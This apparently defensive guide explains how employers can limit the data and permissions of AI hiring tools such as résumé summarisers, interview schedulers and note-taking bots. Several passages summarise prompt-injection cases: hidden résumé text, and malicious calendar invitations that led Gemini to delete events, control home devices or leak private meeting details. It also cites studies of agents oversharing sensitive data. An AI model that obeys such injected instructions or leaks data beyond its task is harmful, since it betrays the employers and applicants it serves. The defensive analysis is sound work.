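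Using the highest rating as the overall risk prevents two mild ratings from hiding a severe one, but it can also hide an improvement. Suppose a firm rates applicant data 0.8 for confidentiality, and rates impact scope 0.9 for the whole ATS and 0.1 for a single résumé. Cutting the summariser's access from 60,000 records to one would lower the overall risk only from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Severity, weights and likelihood

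Every single-number score has some version of this problem, because it combines permissions that do different kinds of harm. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, so a tool that reads 60,000 records gets a lower weight than one that writes a single summary. They do this deliberately because a separate part of their method covers confidentiality, but an employer who used only the weights would get a misleading ranking. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* gives each permission 1, 2 or 3 points by risk, and reading a database gets 3 whether it holds 75 applicants or 60,000.

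That paper uses the points to calculate how much of an agent's potential access each control removes. Limits by department removed 27.9%, and adding software that predicts what each task needs raised this to 84.4%. But the calculation also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In the tests, 21% of tasks lost at least one necessary permission, above the paper's limit of 10%. A hiring firm that reports a smaller blast radius should also report how often recruiters had to finish the tool's work by hand.

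People choose the weights and ratings behind a blast-radius score, and different choices can reverse a ranking. *Bounded Agents* calculates its score as 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, which gives 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a company's main database. Those two would keep their order under almost any sensible weights, but items with closer scores may not.

Consider a key that can read the whole ATS and a key that can delete one role's interview notes, with these invented ratings:

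| Permission | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole ATS | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Delete one role's interview notes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The ratings matter even more than the weights. The table rates the irreversibility of reading at 0 because reading changes nothing in the ATS. But if someone steals 60,000 people's contact details, the disclosure can't be undone. If the firm rated its irreversibility at 0.9 instead, the score with the standard weights would rise from 0.52 to 0.88.

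This is a good reason not to set a pass mark, such as approving every tool below 0.5. Scores can still help a security team decide which of 30 tools to examine first, if it applies the same ratings to all of them. The separate figures are more useful for deciding on a particular tool: how many people's data it can reach, which fields it can access, what it can change and how long it takes to revoke its access.

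Reach does not measure the likelihood of harm. A summariser that can reach 60,000 records may never be attacked, and a firm with a limited budget has to consider that. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which concerns AI that repairs failing computer services, includes likelihood in its definition of blast radius. For each service within reach, it multiplies the service's traffic by the estimated probability that an action will harm it, then adds up the results.

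By the same approach, if an attacker had a 2% chance of success, the example firm's expected loss would be 1,200 records with access to the whole ATS and 1.5 with access to one role. The 2% is the rate for Claude Opus 5 over 15 attempts in the benchmark described earlier, which did not test hiring tools, so these figures are rough. They also hide the worst case, since a 2% chance of losing 60,000 records is a very different problem from a certain loss of 1,200.

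The probability of a successful attack can also change when the tool's permissions don't. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on DB-GPT with four different models. The average hijack rate was 41% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 21% and 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A vendor that switched models could therefore roughly halve or double the hijack rate, perhaps without telling its customers. An employer can reasonably use likelihood to decide which tool to fix first, but it should set each tool's limits on the assumption that an attack will eventually succeed.

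## Limiting a résumé summariser

A résumé summariser can do its main job with two documents, the résumé and the job advert. Ordinary code fetches both and passes them to a model, which fills in a short form. The model has no key to the ATS, no tools and no web access, so injected text can change only what it writes on the form.

The summariser should use the published version of the job advert. The applicant wrote the résumé and can read the advert on the careers page, so the summariser's instructions are the only text in the context window that she doesn't already have. Greenhouse keeps internal notes about a job separate from the public listing, so code can fetch only the listing.

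The form might contain:

- each requirement in the advert, marked "shown", "partly shown" or "not shown";
- the passage in the résumé that supports each mark;
- years of relevant experience, as a number;
- a summary of up to 80 words.

Code discards any form with other values or extra text, and checks that each quoted passage occurs in the résumé. The quote check catches qualifications the model invents but not ones an applicant hides in white type, so the firm still needs a detector for hidden text.

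### What common requests add

Recruiters will want more than one form per applicant. A vendor can meet every such request with a key to the whole ATS, but each request requires much less access.

| Request | Smallest addition | What the model still can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the applicants for a role | None, because code sorts the finished forms | Other applicants' résumés |
| Write a comparison of five finalists | The marks and numbers from five forms | The finalists' names, résumés and summaries |
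| Find past applicants with a particular skill | A fixed list of search filters for the model to fill in | The search results |
| Answer a question about one applicant | The résumé on the recruiter's screen, plus one more field if the question needs it | Everyone else's records |

Mu and colleagues found that models score résumés inconsistently, so small differences in a ranking based on separate forms mean little, and the firm would do better to sort applicants into broad bands. Separate forms do prevent an instruction in one résumé from lowering another applicant's marks. The written comparison keeps this protection if the second model receives only marks and numbers, which leave no room for an instruction. It would still repeat any mark that an applicant had inflated.

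To search past applicants, the model turns a request such as "warehouse experience, applied since 2024" into filters. An ordinary search then runs with the recruiter's permissions and shows the results to the recruiter without the model reading them. Loading the matching résumés into the context would recreate the batch problem.

A recruiter may ask something about an applicant that the résumé doesn't cover, such as salary expectations. Code can check that she is allowed to see that field, fetch it and show the answer only to her. The context should end when she closes the record.

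### What an ATS key can limit

Outside programs connect to an ATS through endpoints, addresses that each handle one kind of request, such as listing applications. The table compares how far four major products let an employer limit what a key can access.

| Product | Type of data | Reading and writing | Single role | Confidential jobs | Private fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Separate permission for each endpoint | Separate | Depends on the user account behind the key | Not part of a Site Admin's automatic access | Individual equality answers have their own permission |
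| Lever | Separate permission for each type of data | Separate | No setting on the key | Separate permission | Equality answers have their own permission |
| Ashby | Broad groups, such as all candidate data | Separate | No setting on the key | Separate switch | Separate switch |
| Workday | Security categories, such as job applications | Separate | Can confine some data to part of the organisation | Depends on the account's security group | Depends on the category |

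Vendors change these settings, so an administrator should confirm the rows for Lever, Ashby and Workday in each product. For example, Greenhouse's *Manage Harvest API credentials permissions* gives 31 August 2026 as the last day for versions 1 and 2 of Harvest, the company's main interface for outside programs.

The replacement, version 3, divides applicants' data more finely. In the old version, retrieving a candidate returned the profile together with applications, attachments, education and employment. Greenhouse's *READ Endpoint Migration Guide* now lists a separate endpoint for each. For example, the tool from the hiring software vendor Sapia.ai retrieves the candidate's record to get an address or location, according to Grancioso's *List of Harvest API permissions*. In version 3, the application includes a location, so a tool that needs only that could do without the profile, which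 holds the phone number and email address.

Greenhouse's narrowest permission is still too broad for a résumé summariser. Permission to list attachments covers cover letters, offer documents and signed agreements as well as résumés. A program can filter its request to one application's files, but the key also works without the filter. Greenhouse told users of the old version that access within an endpoint was "binary: everything or nothing". It has since divided the endpoints, which reduces the types of data a key gives access to, but not the number of people whose data it exposes.

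Greenhouse ties each request to a user account that must have permission to see the data, so the account behind the key could in principle limit it to one role. However, Greenhouse tells customers to make an integration's account a Site Admin, who can see every job that isn't confidential, and to grant all the extra permissions available at that level. Following this advice makes integrations less likely to fail, but it removes the one control that could have separated the roles.

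It's unclear whether a customer can ignore that advice. Ethyca, which sells privacy software, says the version 3 list endpoints return no data unless the account is Site Admin. Glean's help page *GREENHOUSE-3* also requires a Site Admin account, so that its workplace search tool can read every job and candidate. But Greenhouse's documentation marks only some endpoints as restricted to Site Admins, and says that the list of jobs depends on what the caller may see. The example firm could test this with the dummy applicants by creating an account with access to one role and using it to request applications. If only that role's dummy came back, the firm could limit each key to 75 applicants. If nothing came back, Ethyca would be right, at least for that endpoint.

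Restricting a Greenhouse key to particular internet addresses is also worthwhile, because a stolen copy then won't work from anywhere else. An administrator should also choose permissions explicitly, because connection software may otherwise fill in its own. Workato's *Migrate your Greenhouse connection to v3* says that its connector gets a default set if the permissions field is left blank.

According to Apideck's *Greenhouse*, a connection that makes no requests for 24 hours can't renew itself, and someone has to approve it again. This limit closes forgotten connections, but it doesn't affect a tool that checks for new applications every hour or a thief who keeps using the key.

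### Releasing one record at a time

The employer can close the remaining gap with an intermediate service, a small program that holds the ATS key and gives the summariser one résumé at a time:

1. The ATS notifies the service of a new application.
2. The service checks that the role is open and that the application has no summary yet.
3. It requests that application's attachments, selects the résumé and downloads it.
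4. It extracts the text, removes unnecessary personal details and adds the published advert.
5. It sends this to the summariser under a random reference number and accepts one form back for that number.

The summariser never chooses a record, so an attacker can't reach other records by changing a record number, as Carroll and Curry did at McHire. The service should download each résumé itself instead of giving the summariser a link, because Greenhouse's download links work for seven days. An employer should assume that a link will still work after the key used to obtain it stops working. At 50 applications a day, a summariser that received links would have about 350 working ones at any time.

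The service still has a key that reaches 60,000 records, but no model can use it, and the vendor never receives it. The firm can restrict the key to the service's internet address and cap how many records it can fetch per hour. The documentation for Greenhouse's retired version gives a limit of 50 requests every ten seconds. At that rate, a thief requesting one record at a time could copy all 60,000 in three hours and twenty minutes, so the ATS's own limit may give little protection.

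Step 4 is the weakest point because the text extractor opens files from strangers, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file take over the program. The extractor should therefore run in a separate process without the key.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for personal assistants, called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent holds the user's profile, and a "data minimiser" passes only the necessary details to a temporary agent that is shut down when the task ends. The minimiser adjusts its rules based on how earlier tasks went, which makes sense for an assistant with varied tasks, such as booking flights and ordering dinner. A résumé summariser does the same task every time, so a fixed list of fields is enough and is easier to check.

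Somebody has to build and maintain the service. A small employer without engineers could instead ask recruiters to upload résumés by hand, which is slow but needs no key. It could also use a summariser built into its ATS, since the vendor already holds the data and nobody else receives a key. It should still ask the vendor whether the model can fetch other records.

### The legal duty to collect less

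Employers in Europe have to limit this data even if nobody attacks the tool. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. The UK has the same rule.

In its November 2024 audit report, *AI tools in recruitment*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that some tools collected far more personal information than they needed. Some kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates without those people's knowledge. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often just from their names, or let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. In June 2025, the ICO's strategy on AI and biometrics made automated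 decisions in recruitment a priority for further scrutiny.

The EU's AI Act classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The GDPR duty already applies.

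### Removing fields the task does not need

The intermediate service can replace or withhold most personal details before the vendor receives anything.

| Data | What the summariser gets |
|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number | Nothing; the reference number links the form to the record |
| Home address | Nothing, or "yes" or "no" if the job requires living within a certain distance |
| Salary history and expectations | Nothing |
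| Answers to equality questions | Nothing |
| Interview notes, past rejections, other applications | Nothing |

Equality data needs particular care because Greenhouse stores answers to the US government's standard questionnaire separately from answers to the employer's own questions, so an employer that withholds only the first set still exposes the second. Greenhouse's in-app report on the standard questionnaire shows only anonymous totals, but the API endpoint returns each person's answers on race, gender, disability and veteran status. Grancioso's *How to Assign the Necessary Permissions to the Harvest API Key* includes permission to use this endpoint for Sapia.ai's US customers. A vendor might reasonably want the data to check its scores for bias, but that check can run separately, with its own API key and without a model.

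Withholding a field is easy, but the same details also appear in the résumé's text. The ATS usually has the applicant's name, email address and phone number from the application form, so code can delete exact matches from the text. This method will miss a nickname or a second email address, and finding those requires software that recognises personal details in general.

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested such software on requests that AI agents send to outside tools. They first measured how much agents share without it on 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the requests contained at least one sensitive detail that the tool didn't need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. Li and Xu then told the models to share as little as possible and gave them examples.

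| Model | Requests that overshared, ordinary instructions | Requests that overshared, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

These models are old and the sample is small, but the result agrees with the more recent test by Fu and colleagues.

Li and Xu's alternative is a program that rewrites each request before it is sent, deleting details, making them vaguer, shortening them or replacing them with invented ones. Across 307 requests from live models, this cut their measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%. The measure multiplies each unnecessary detail's sensitivity (1 to 4) by how little the employer can trust the recipient (0.2 for software on the user's own device, 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement) and adds the results. A phone number, an email address and a street address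 sent to a vendor under contract would score (4 + 4 + 3) × 0.8 = 8.8.

However, the program can score only the details it finds. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a language tool raised this to 73.9%. If each résumé contained three direct identifiers and the program's chance of finding each were independent, the standard version would remove all three from only 8% of résumés, and the version with the language tool from 40%. The real figures would vary, since email addresses are probably easier to find than names, but a vendor that promises to "remove personal data" should be able to say how much it misses.

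The loss of accuracy also depends on what the researchers counted. In the live test, every rewritten request remained valid, meaning it still had the fields the tool required. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests that had lost the addresses they needed. In 50 scenarios from outside their test set, only 60% of the rewritten requests remained valid. The program also rewrote 10% of harmless requests.

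The program treats the name of a cancer hospital as a sign of illness and "bankruptcy attorney" as a sign of financial trouble. That is sensible in a weather search, but in a nurse's or lawyer's résumé those words describe work history, so a general privacy filter could delete the applicant's best qualification.

The example firm can test the effect of removing the fields on 100 past résumés. It would run each one through the summariser twice unchanged and once with the fields removed, then count how many forms differ. The two unchanged runs show how much the model's output varies anyway. If 8 forms differed between those runs and 10 differed after the removal, the missing fields probably made little difference. If 25 differed after the removal, somebody should check what the summariser lost.

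### What the summariser may write

The finished form should enter the ATS only after a recruiter accepts it. Until then it stays as a draft in the intermediate service, where no other tool can read it. At 50 applications a day and 30 seconds each, reviewing the drafts would take the firm's recruiters about 25 minutes a day in total. Some will accept drafts without reading them, so the screen should show the form beside the résumé as a person would see it, with the quoted passages highlighted. A quoted passage that can't be highlighted because it isn't visible on the page is a strong sign of hidden text.

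The summariser should never move or reject an applicant. In Greenhouse, moving an application can trigger automatic emails, and a rejection can include an email sent immediately or scheduled for later. Greenhouse's *WRITE Endpoint Migration Guide* lists separate endpoints for adding notes and moving applications, so an employer can allow the first and refuse the second. Ashby has traditionally covered both with one permission to write candidate data, so there the intermediate service has to allow notes and block moves.

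Even permission to add notes allows more than a summary requires, because the same Greenhouse endpoint records emails and activities in the applicant's history. Someone who stole the key could log an email that nobody sent. The service should always set the type to "note" and choose the applicant itself. The key should not have permission to read notes, because that would also expose interview feedback and logged emails.

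Other places to store a summary are worse. Writing it to a custom field on the application requires a permission that also allows changes to the recruiter, the source and the rejection date. Attaching it as a file is risky because Greenhouse reclassifies the original résumé as "other" when another document labelled as a résumé is uploaded. A manipulated tool could therefore substitute a false résumé without the recruiter noticing.

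The summary should be plain text. The service removes formatting code, images and web addresses before saving the summary, which closes the route that EchoLeak used. Recruiters who want an applicant's portfolio link can open it from the original résumé, where they can see that the applicant supplied it.

The summariser also needs no permission to edit job adverts, although a vendor that bundles several features may ask for it. Somebody might write in Greenhouse's internal job notes that a role replaces an employee who doesn't yet know they are leaving. If a tool reads that note while improving an advert, the detail could end up in the public text. The old version of Harvest had separate endpoints for editing an advert and publishing it. Version 3 combines them and limits changes only by the account's permissions, so a tool with a Site Admin account could probably do both. A feature that drafts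 adverts should read only the existing public text and return a draft for a recruiter to copy into the ATS.

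## Limiting an interview scheduler

Unlike a résumé summariser, an interview scheduler has to email applicants and put events in colleagues' calendars. Vendors often ask for full access to those calendars, but a single booking needs much less. Ordinary code can handle every step of a booking except reading the applicant's reply.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose an applicant is due to meet three interviewers for an hour.

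| Step | What the tool does | Smallest permission that works |
|---|---|---|
| Find free times | Compares three calendars over the next two weeks | See when those three people are busy, without event details |
| Propose times | Emails the applicant five possible slots | Send a standard message to the address in her record |
| Read the reply | Works out which slot she chose | Read mail sent to one address used only for scheduling |
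| Create the event | Books the interview | Write to one calendar that holds only interviews |
| Notify people | Sends invitations and reminders | Invite the applicant and those three interviewers |

If the applicant picks a slot on a web page instead of replying, the third step needs no mailbox access and no model. Some applicants will still reply, perhaps to ask for a step-free room or a later week. Those replies should go to a dedicated address, because a recruiter's own mailbox also contains salary negotiations and references. Google and Microsoft both separate permission to send mail from permission to read it, so the code that proposes times needs only permission to send.

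### What the calendar permissions allow

The table compares Google's list of calendar scopes with Microsoft's reference for Graph, the interface that outside programs use to reach Microsoft 365.

| Access | Google Calendar | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Busy times only | Has its own scope | No separate permission |
| Basic event details | No separate scope | Events without their description, attachments and extensions |
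| Full event contents | Read events on all the user's calendars | Read events, including descriptions |
| Writing | View and edit events on all the user's calendars | Create, read, change and delete events |
| Writing only to calendars the tool created | Has its own scope | No separate permission |

Google's broadest scope also lets a program share calendars and delete them permanently. Neither company lists a permission that allows creating events but not deleting them, so a firm has to enforce that limit elsewhere.

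Customers have long complained that Microsoft has no free/busy permission. sebastianheil (2021) asked for one in *More granualar calendar permissions (free/busy)*, and another customer wanted outside programs to write events without seeing attachments and meeting notes. The closest substitute is access to basic details, which apparently still include titles and attendees.

A firm also has to decide whose calendars the permission covers. Jicoo's *Microsoft 365 Permissions Required for Calendar Integration* describes a scheduler with delegated access, which can reach only what the signed-in user can. Application access needs no signed-in user and covers every mailbox in the organisation. Ungerboeck's Outlook integration uses application access, with read and write permission.

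Administrators can use a policy to limit an application to chosen mailboxes. Microsoft mentions this policy for the permissions to read full calendar details and to write to calendars, but not for the permission to read basic details across the organisation. A firm may therefore have to choose between limiting which details the scheduler sees and limiting whose calendars it sees. A dedicated scheduling account can avoid this choice, because it signs in like an employee and sees only what interviewers share with it, which can be just their busy times. This arrangement also suits Google, whose scopes cover the calendars that the account can access.

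Vendors request different levels of calendar access. For Google calendars, Cronofy, which supplies scheduling software to other companies, requests the broadest scope in its standard organisation-wide connection but also offers a free/busy mode. For Microsoft calendars, it uses basic calendar details to find free times and write access to manage events. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists Google's broadest scope as required even to create one event. Old connections also need checking, because Calendly tokens issued before Calendly introduced scopes keep full access by default, while new ones have no access until somebody approves it.

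Narrow scopes don't always work the first time. In *Scope issue Calendar API*, a developer requested free/busy access and a separate calendar for the program's own events, much as the table of steps suggests, and got an "insufficient permission" error when trying to list the calendars. Google advises developers to choose the "most narrowly focused scope possible", but a vendor under time pressure may well respond to such an error by requesting access to everything.

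### What event contents reveal

A calendar event can expose confidential information in several fields. The title might pair an employee's name with "exit meeting", the attendees might include the head of HR and an employment lawyer, and the description might give the severance terms. For a takeover negotiation, the attendee list alone could reveal the other company, and the dial-in link might let a stranger join the call. Removing descriptions would hide the severance terms, but the title and attendees would still reveal the dismissal.

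A scheduler can leak such details without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three agents on 12 routine office tasks for the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. One task was to schedule a meeting when the notes mentioned possible legal action against outside attendees. None of the agents handled all 12 tasks both correctly and safely, and they often finished a task but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. Limiting a scheduler to busy times keeps such notes out of its reach.

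### Attacks through calendar invitations

Full event access also lets strangers' text into the tool. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents, which required only the victim's email address. Most of the attacks put the injected text in an event's title, and it took effect when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. Depending on the attack, Gemini then deleted an event, opened the windows of a connected home, started a video call that showed the victim, or sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

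Google had designed the assistant so that its calendar component could not start other components. Only a central model could do that, but it received the calendar component's output, including the injected text. The text took effect when the victim next typed something, such as a thank-you.

The researchers rated 14 scenarios by likelihood and by the worst of their financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They then estimated the risk with a set of defences in place.

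| Scenarios | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing emails; streaming the victim's video; opening windows; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages; switching on a boiler; switching lights; locating the victim | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting or adding events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
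| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, but 10 of 14 threats is 71%. The figure would fit if they counted the video attack twice (11 of 15), since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email. They also did not demonstrate all 14 themselves. Another researcher had already shown the disinformation attack, and Nassi and colleagues describe the worm as something attackers could build.

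The ratings are for harm to private individuals, so an employer would rate some scenarios differently. Deleting an event is rated minor because the victim can easily reschedule, but 200 interviews deleted overnight would be harder to reschedule.

The lower ratings are also based on a person triggering the attack. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, one of which is higher when the victim has to do less. With the defences, the average is 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack is no longer rated "unlikely". A scheduler that reads new events by itself needs no help from a victim, so the victim score would rise from 2 to 3 and the average to 1.33. The risk of meeting details being stolen would then go from medium to high.

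The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them, but it sped up work on its defences. It added confirmation requests for risky actions, better detection of suspicious links, and a classifier for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. The confirmation requests would help least with a scheduler, because it usually runs when nobody is there to answer them.

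A new attack got past Google's defences by January 2026. The security company Miggo hid instructions in a calendar invitation's description, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised a day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event, and gave the user a harmless answer. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports Miggo's explanation that Gemini's reasoning could still be manipulated despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study.

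Google confirmed and fixed this flaw too, according to SecurityWeek. Miggo said filters that look for suspicious patterns were inadequate because the instructions resembled ordinary requests. The attack needed only permission to read events and write new ones, which many schedulers have. It did not need an email or web link.

Criminals already send malicious calendar invitations in bulk, though mostly to fool people rather than AI tools. In *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted over 118,000 such emails in September 2026 and over 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Check Point sells protection against them, but its rival Sublime Security also saw a steep rise. Zorz warns that when a filter quarantines the email, the event may remain on the calendar, where a scheduler with full access could still read it. In *Cybercriminals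 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reports that criminals are now developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports two attacks on an agent's calendar feature, one meant to make it delete the wrong event and the other to make it create conflicting events. Each was tried 25 times and never succeeded. The agent tended to ask its user for confirmation. Altering its configuration files might have suppressed that habit, but neither attack did so. The deletion attack targeted a feature that found events by searching their text, so a scheduler should identify events by a unique number.

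An employer can also stop strangers' invitations from appearing automatically in Google Calendar. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) recommends the setting that adds an invitation only after the recipient responds by email. Google's middle option, which automatically adds invitations from known senders, is weaker for recruiters because they have usually exchanged emails with the applicants who might attack them.

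### Why an applicant's reply is untrusted

An applicant's reply deserves no more trust than her résumé, and the tool that reads it can do more. If a scheduler with full write access followed instructions in her email, she could use it to change interviewers' calendars, much as a user caused Hardy's compiler to overwrite the billing file.

The candidate's text can also reach interviewers' own AI assistants. If the scheduler copies her name or a remark from her email into an event's title, those assistants may read it when they check the day's meetings. Nassi and colleagues used the same route, except that here the invitation comes from inside the firm. Even the name field on the application form therefore needs limits on its length and characters.

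### A narrower design

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) used a calendar scheduler as one of three test cases in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, one model reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list to a second model, which can act but never sees the original text. These formats cannot carry an injected instruction, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all three cases. The researchers tested simplified agents rather than finished products, and their defence does not stop somebody from giving false information.

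An interview scheduler doesn't even need the second model, because ordinary code can act on the answer. The example firm could use the same kind of intermediate service as for résumés, with these rules:

- The model sees one reply and the five slots on offer. It returns a slot number, "none of these", "wants to cancel" or "needs a person".
- Code writes every message from a fixed template. The applicant's email address comes from her record, never from her reply.
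- Code invites only the applicant and the interviewers whom the recruiter has named.
- Code creates events only on the interview calendar, and its requests never include a deletion.
- Code ignores attachments and passes any invitation from the applicant to a coordinator.

The applicant and the interviewers should get separate calendar events, so that a scorecard link or a note for the interviewers cannot end up in the applicant's invitation. The code should also check that the slot is still free just before booking it.

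An applicant who manipulates this model can make it choose the wrong slot for her own interview or send a needless message to a coordinator. The model never sees invitations from strangers, but fake invitations could still make an interviewer look busy.

Vendors can test a least-privilege scheduler without risking real calendars. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a simulated Google Calendar for testing attacks that arrive through invitations and event descriptions.

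### The 1,500 calendars before and after

To apply the measuring procedure, suppose each of the 40 roles has three interviewers of its own, so 120 people conduct interviews. Also suppose that each employee has 15 calendar entries a week, and that the interview calendar holds about 450 interviews from the past month and the next two weeks, with an administrator's rule removing older ones.

| What an attacker could reach | Full write access to the firm's calendars | Narrower design |
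|---|---|---|
| Staff calendars open to a manipulated model | 1,500 | 0 |
| People a manipulated model could write to | Anyone | The applicant and her three interviewers, from templates |
| Staff calendars a thief could read with the stolen keys | 1,500, with full contents | 120, busy times only |
| Entries a thief could change or delete | About 90,000 over the next four weeks | About 450 |
| Data in a break-in at the vendor | All 1,500 calendars | Applicants' replies, about 300 a month |

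The last row assumes that the firm runs the intermediate service and the vendor supplies only the model. If the firm uses Microsoft's basic details instead of busy times, the thief could probably also see meeting titles and attendees on the 120 calendars, or on all 1,500 if the firm can't restrict the permission to chosen mailboxes.

A stolen key would still be dangerous because the rules on recipients and deletion are in the service's code, not in the calendar permission. A thief using the key directly could delete interviews or invite anyone to a fake one from the firm's real account. A test with the key should include deleting a dummy interview and inviting an outside address. If both work, the firm needs to restrict where the key can be used and set an alert for unusual requests.

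### What the limits cost

Under these rules, a coordinator handles rescheduling, cancellations and changes of interviewer. If one in five of the 300 monthly interviews needed a change and each change took five minutes, the changes would take five hours a month. An unrestricted scheduler might do most of that work itself, but the Rule of Two would require a person to approve its actions. At half a minute each, 300 approvals would take two and a half hours a month. The narrower design can make ordinary bookings without approval because the model that reads the reply has no access to calendars and cannot send anything.

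The limit on rescheduling is the easiest to relax. The applicant is entitled to ask for another time, so code could offer new slots and move the event that matches her reference number. A manipulated model could then move only her own interview. The firm might still want a person involved in changes on the day of the interview, when three interviewers have already planned around it.

Replacing an interviewer is harder to automate because the tool has to check more calendars and invite someone new. The recruiter could name two reserves for each role in advance, which would raise the number of people whose busy times the tool can see from 120 to at most 200.

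Busy times are also less useful than full calendar details. A coordinator who sees "focus time, can move" will often book over it, but the scheduler treats the block as unavailable. Interviewers can mark such blocks as free, but many will forget, so the tool will offer applicants fewer slots.

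## Limiting a note-taking bot

A scheduler can work from busy times, but a note-taking bot needs access to the whole conversation. An employer can't control what a candidate says, but it can limit which meetings the bot joins, who can open the notes, what the summarising model can access and how long it keeps the recordings.

### What an interview recording contains

An application form collects only what the firm asks for, but in an hour's conversation a candidate may mention that she left her last job because of an illness, that she looks after a disabled parent, or that her visa expires in March. The firm can keep a tool from reading an ATS field, but it can't filter what a candidate says before the bot records it.

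Interviewers often speak most freely after the candidate has left. If they stay on the same call, the bot may record their doubts about her along with her answers. Debriefs, which Ashby's note-taker also records, consist largely of such remarks.

A recording also contains the candidate's voice, which software can turn into a voiceprint, a set of measurements that distinguishes one speaker from another. If a voiceprint is stolen, the candidate can't change her voice the way she could change a password.

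### How the bot finds and joins a meeting

Most bots find interviews through a calendar. The bot from the note-taking service Fireflies joins every meeting with a video link by default, according to Fireflies' *Pre-Meeting Setup*. At the example firm, each interviewer has 15 calendar entries a week, and fewer than two are interviews, so the bot could join up to 13 other meetings.

Users can turn automatic joining off or limit it to meetings they own. They can also write rules that make the bot skip meetings with certain keywords or email domains, but keyword rules only work if people title their meetings predictably. The example firm has a simpler option. Its interviews have their own calendar, so it can give the bot an account with access to only that calendar.

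Old calendar connections also need checking. Carleton College's *An uninvited guest* warns that Otter.ai, another note-taking service, may still join and record meetings for people who connected it to their calendars long ago and no longer use it. Changing the setting for joining meetings may not stop this, because the bot stays on for events where someone switched it on by hand, according to SCRMC's *Turning Off Otter AI notetaker* (2025). Revoking calendar access is more reliable.

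A candidate who once signed up for a note-taking bot may also bring it without realising. The firm's own settings wouldn't affect it, so the interviewer has to refuse it entry. Meeting hosts can do this with a waiting room, and Fireflies says its bot can't capture anything until somebody admits it.

A waiting room doesn't stop software that runs on a participant's own computer. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Granola takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no bot appears in the meeting. An employer can limit what staff install on its laptops, but not what candidates install on theirs.

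### Who gets the notes

Many note-taking tools share their output widely by default. The table compares four products, using Fireflies' *How to control who gets meeting recaps*, Spinach's *How to modify summary recipients*, Fyxer's *Stopping meeting notes from being shared with external attendees* and help pages from Microsoft. The Fyxer row dates from 2025 and the Teams row from 2024, so an administrator should check that they are still current.

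| Product | Default audience | Narrower settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fireflies | Recap email to everyone on the invitation; full notes open to the firm's whole workspace and anyone with the link | Email only to the owner; notes open only to the owner and people the owner names |
| Spinach | Everyone on the invitation | Internal attendees only; host only |
| Fyxer | Everyone who attended, including outsiders | Only the user |
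| Microsoft Teams | Everyone invited, and anyone with the meeting link | Organisers only; named people |

With the first three defaults, the candidate gets a copy of the interview notes. Two of the vendors advise against that. Spinach recommends sending summaries to internal attendees only, and Fireflies' *How to Share Meeting Recaps* suggests its "Only Owner" setting for interviews. The other four Fireflies settings all open the notes to the candidate, the entire workspace or both. The term "Participants" in these settings includes the candidate.

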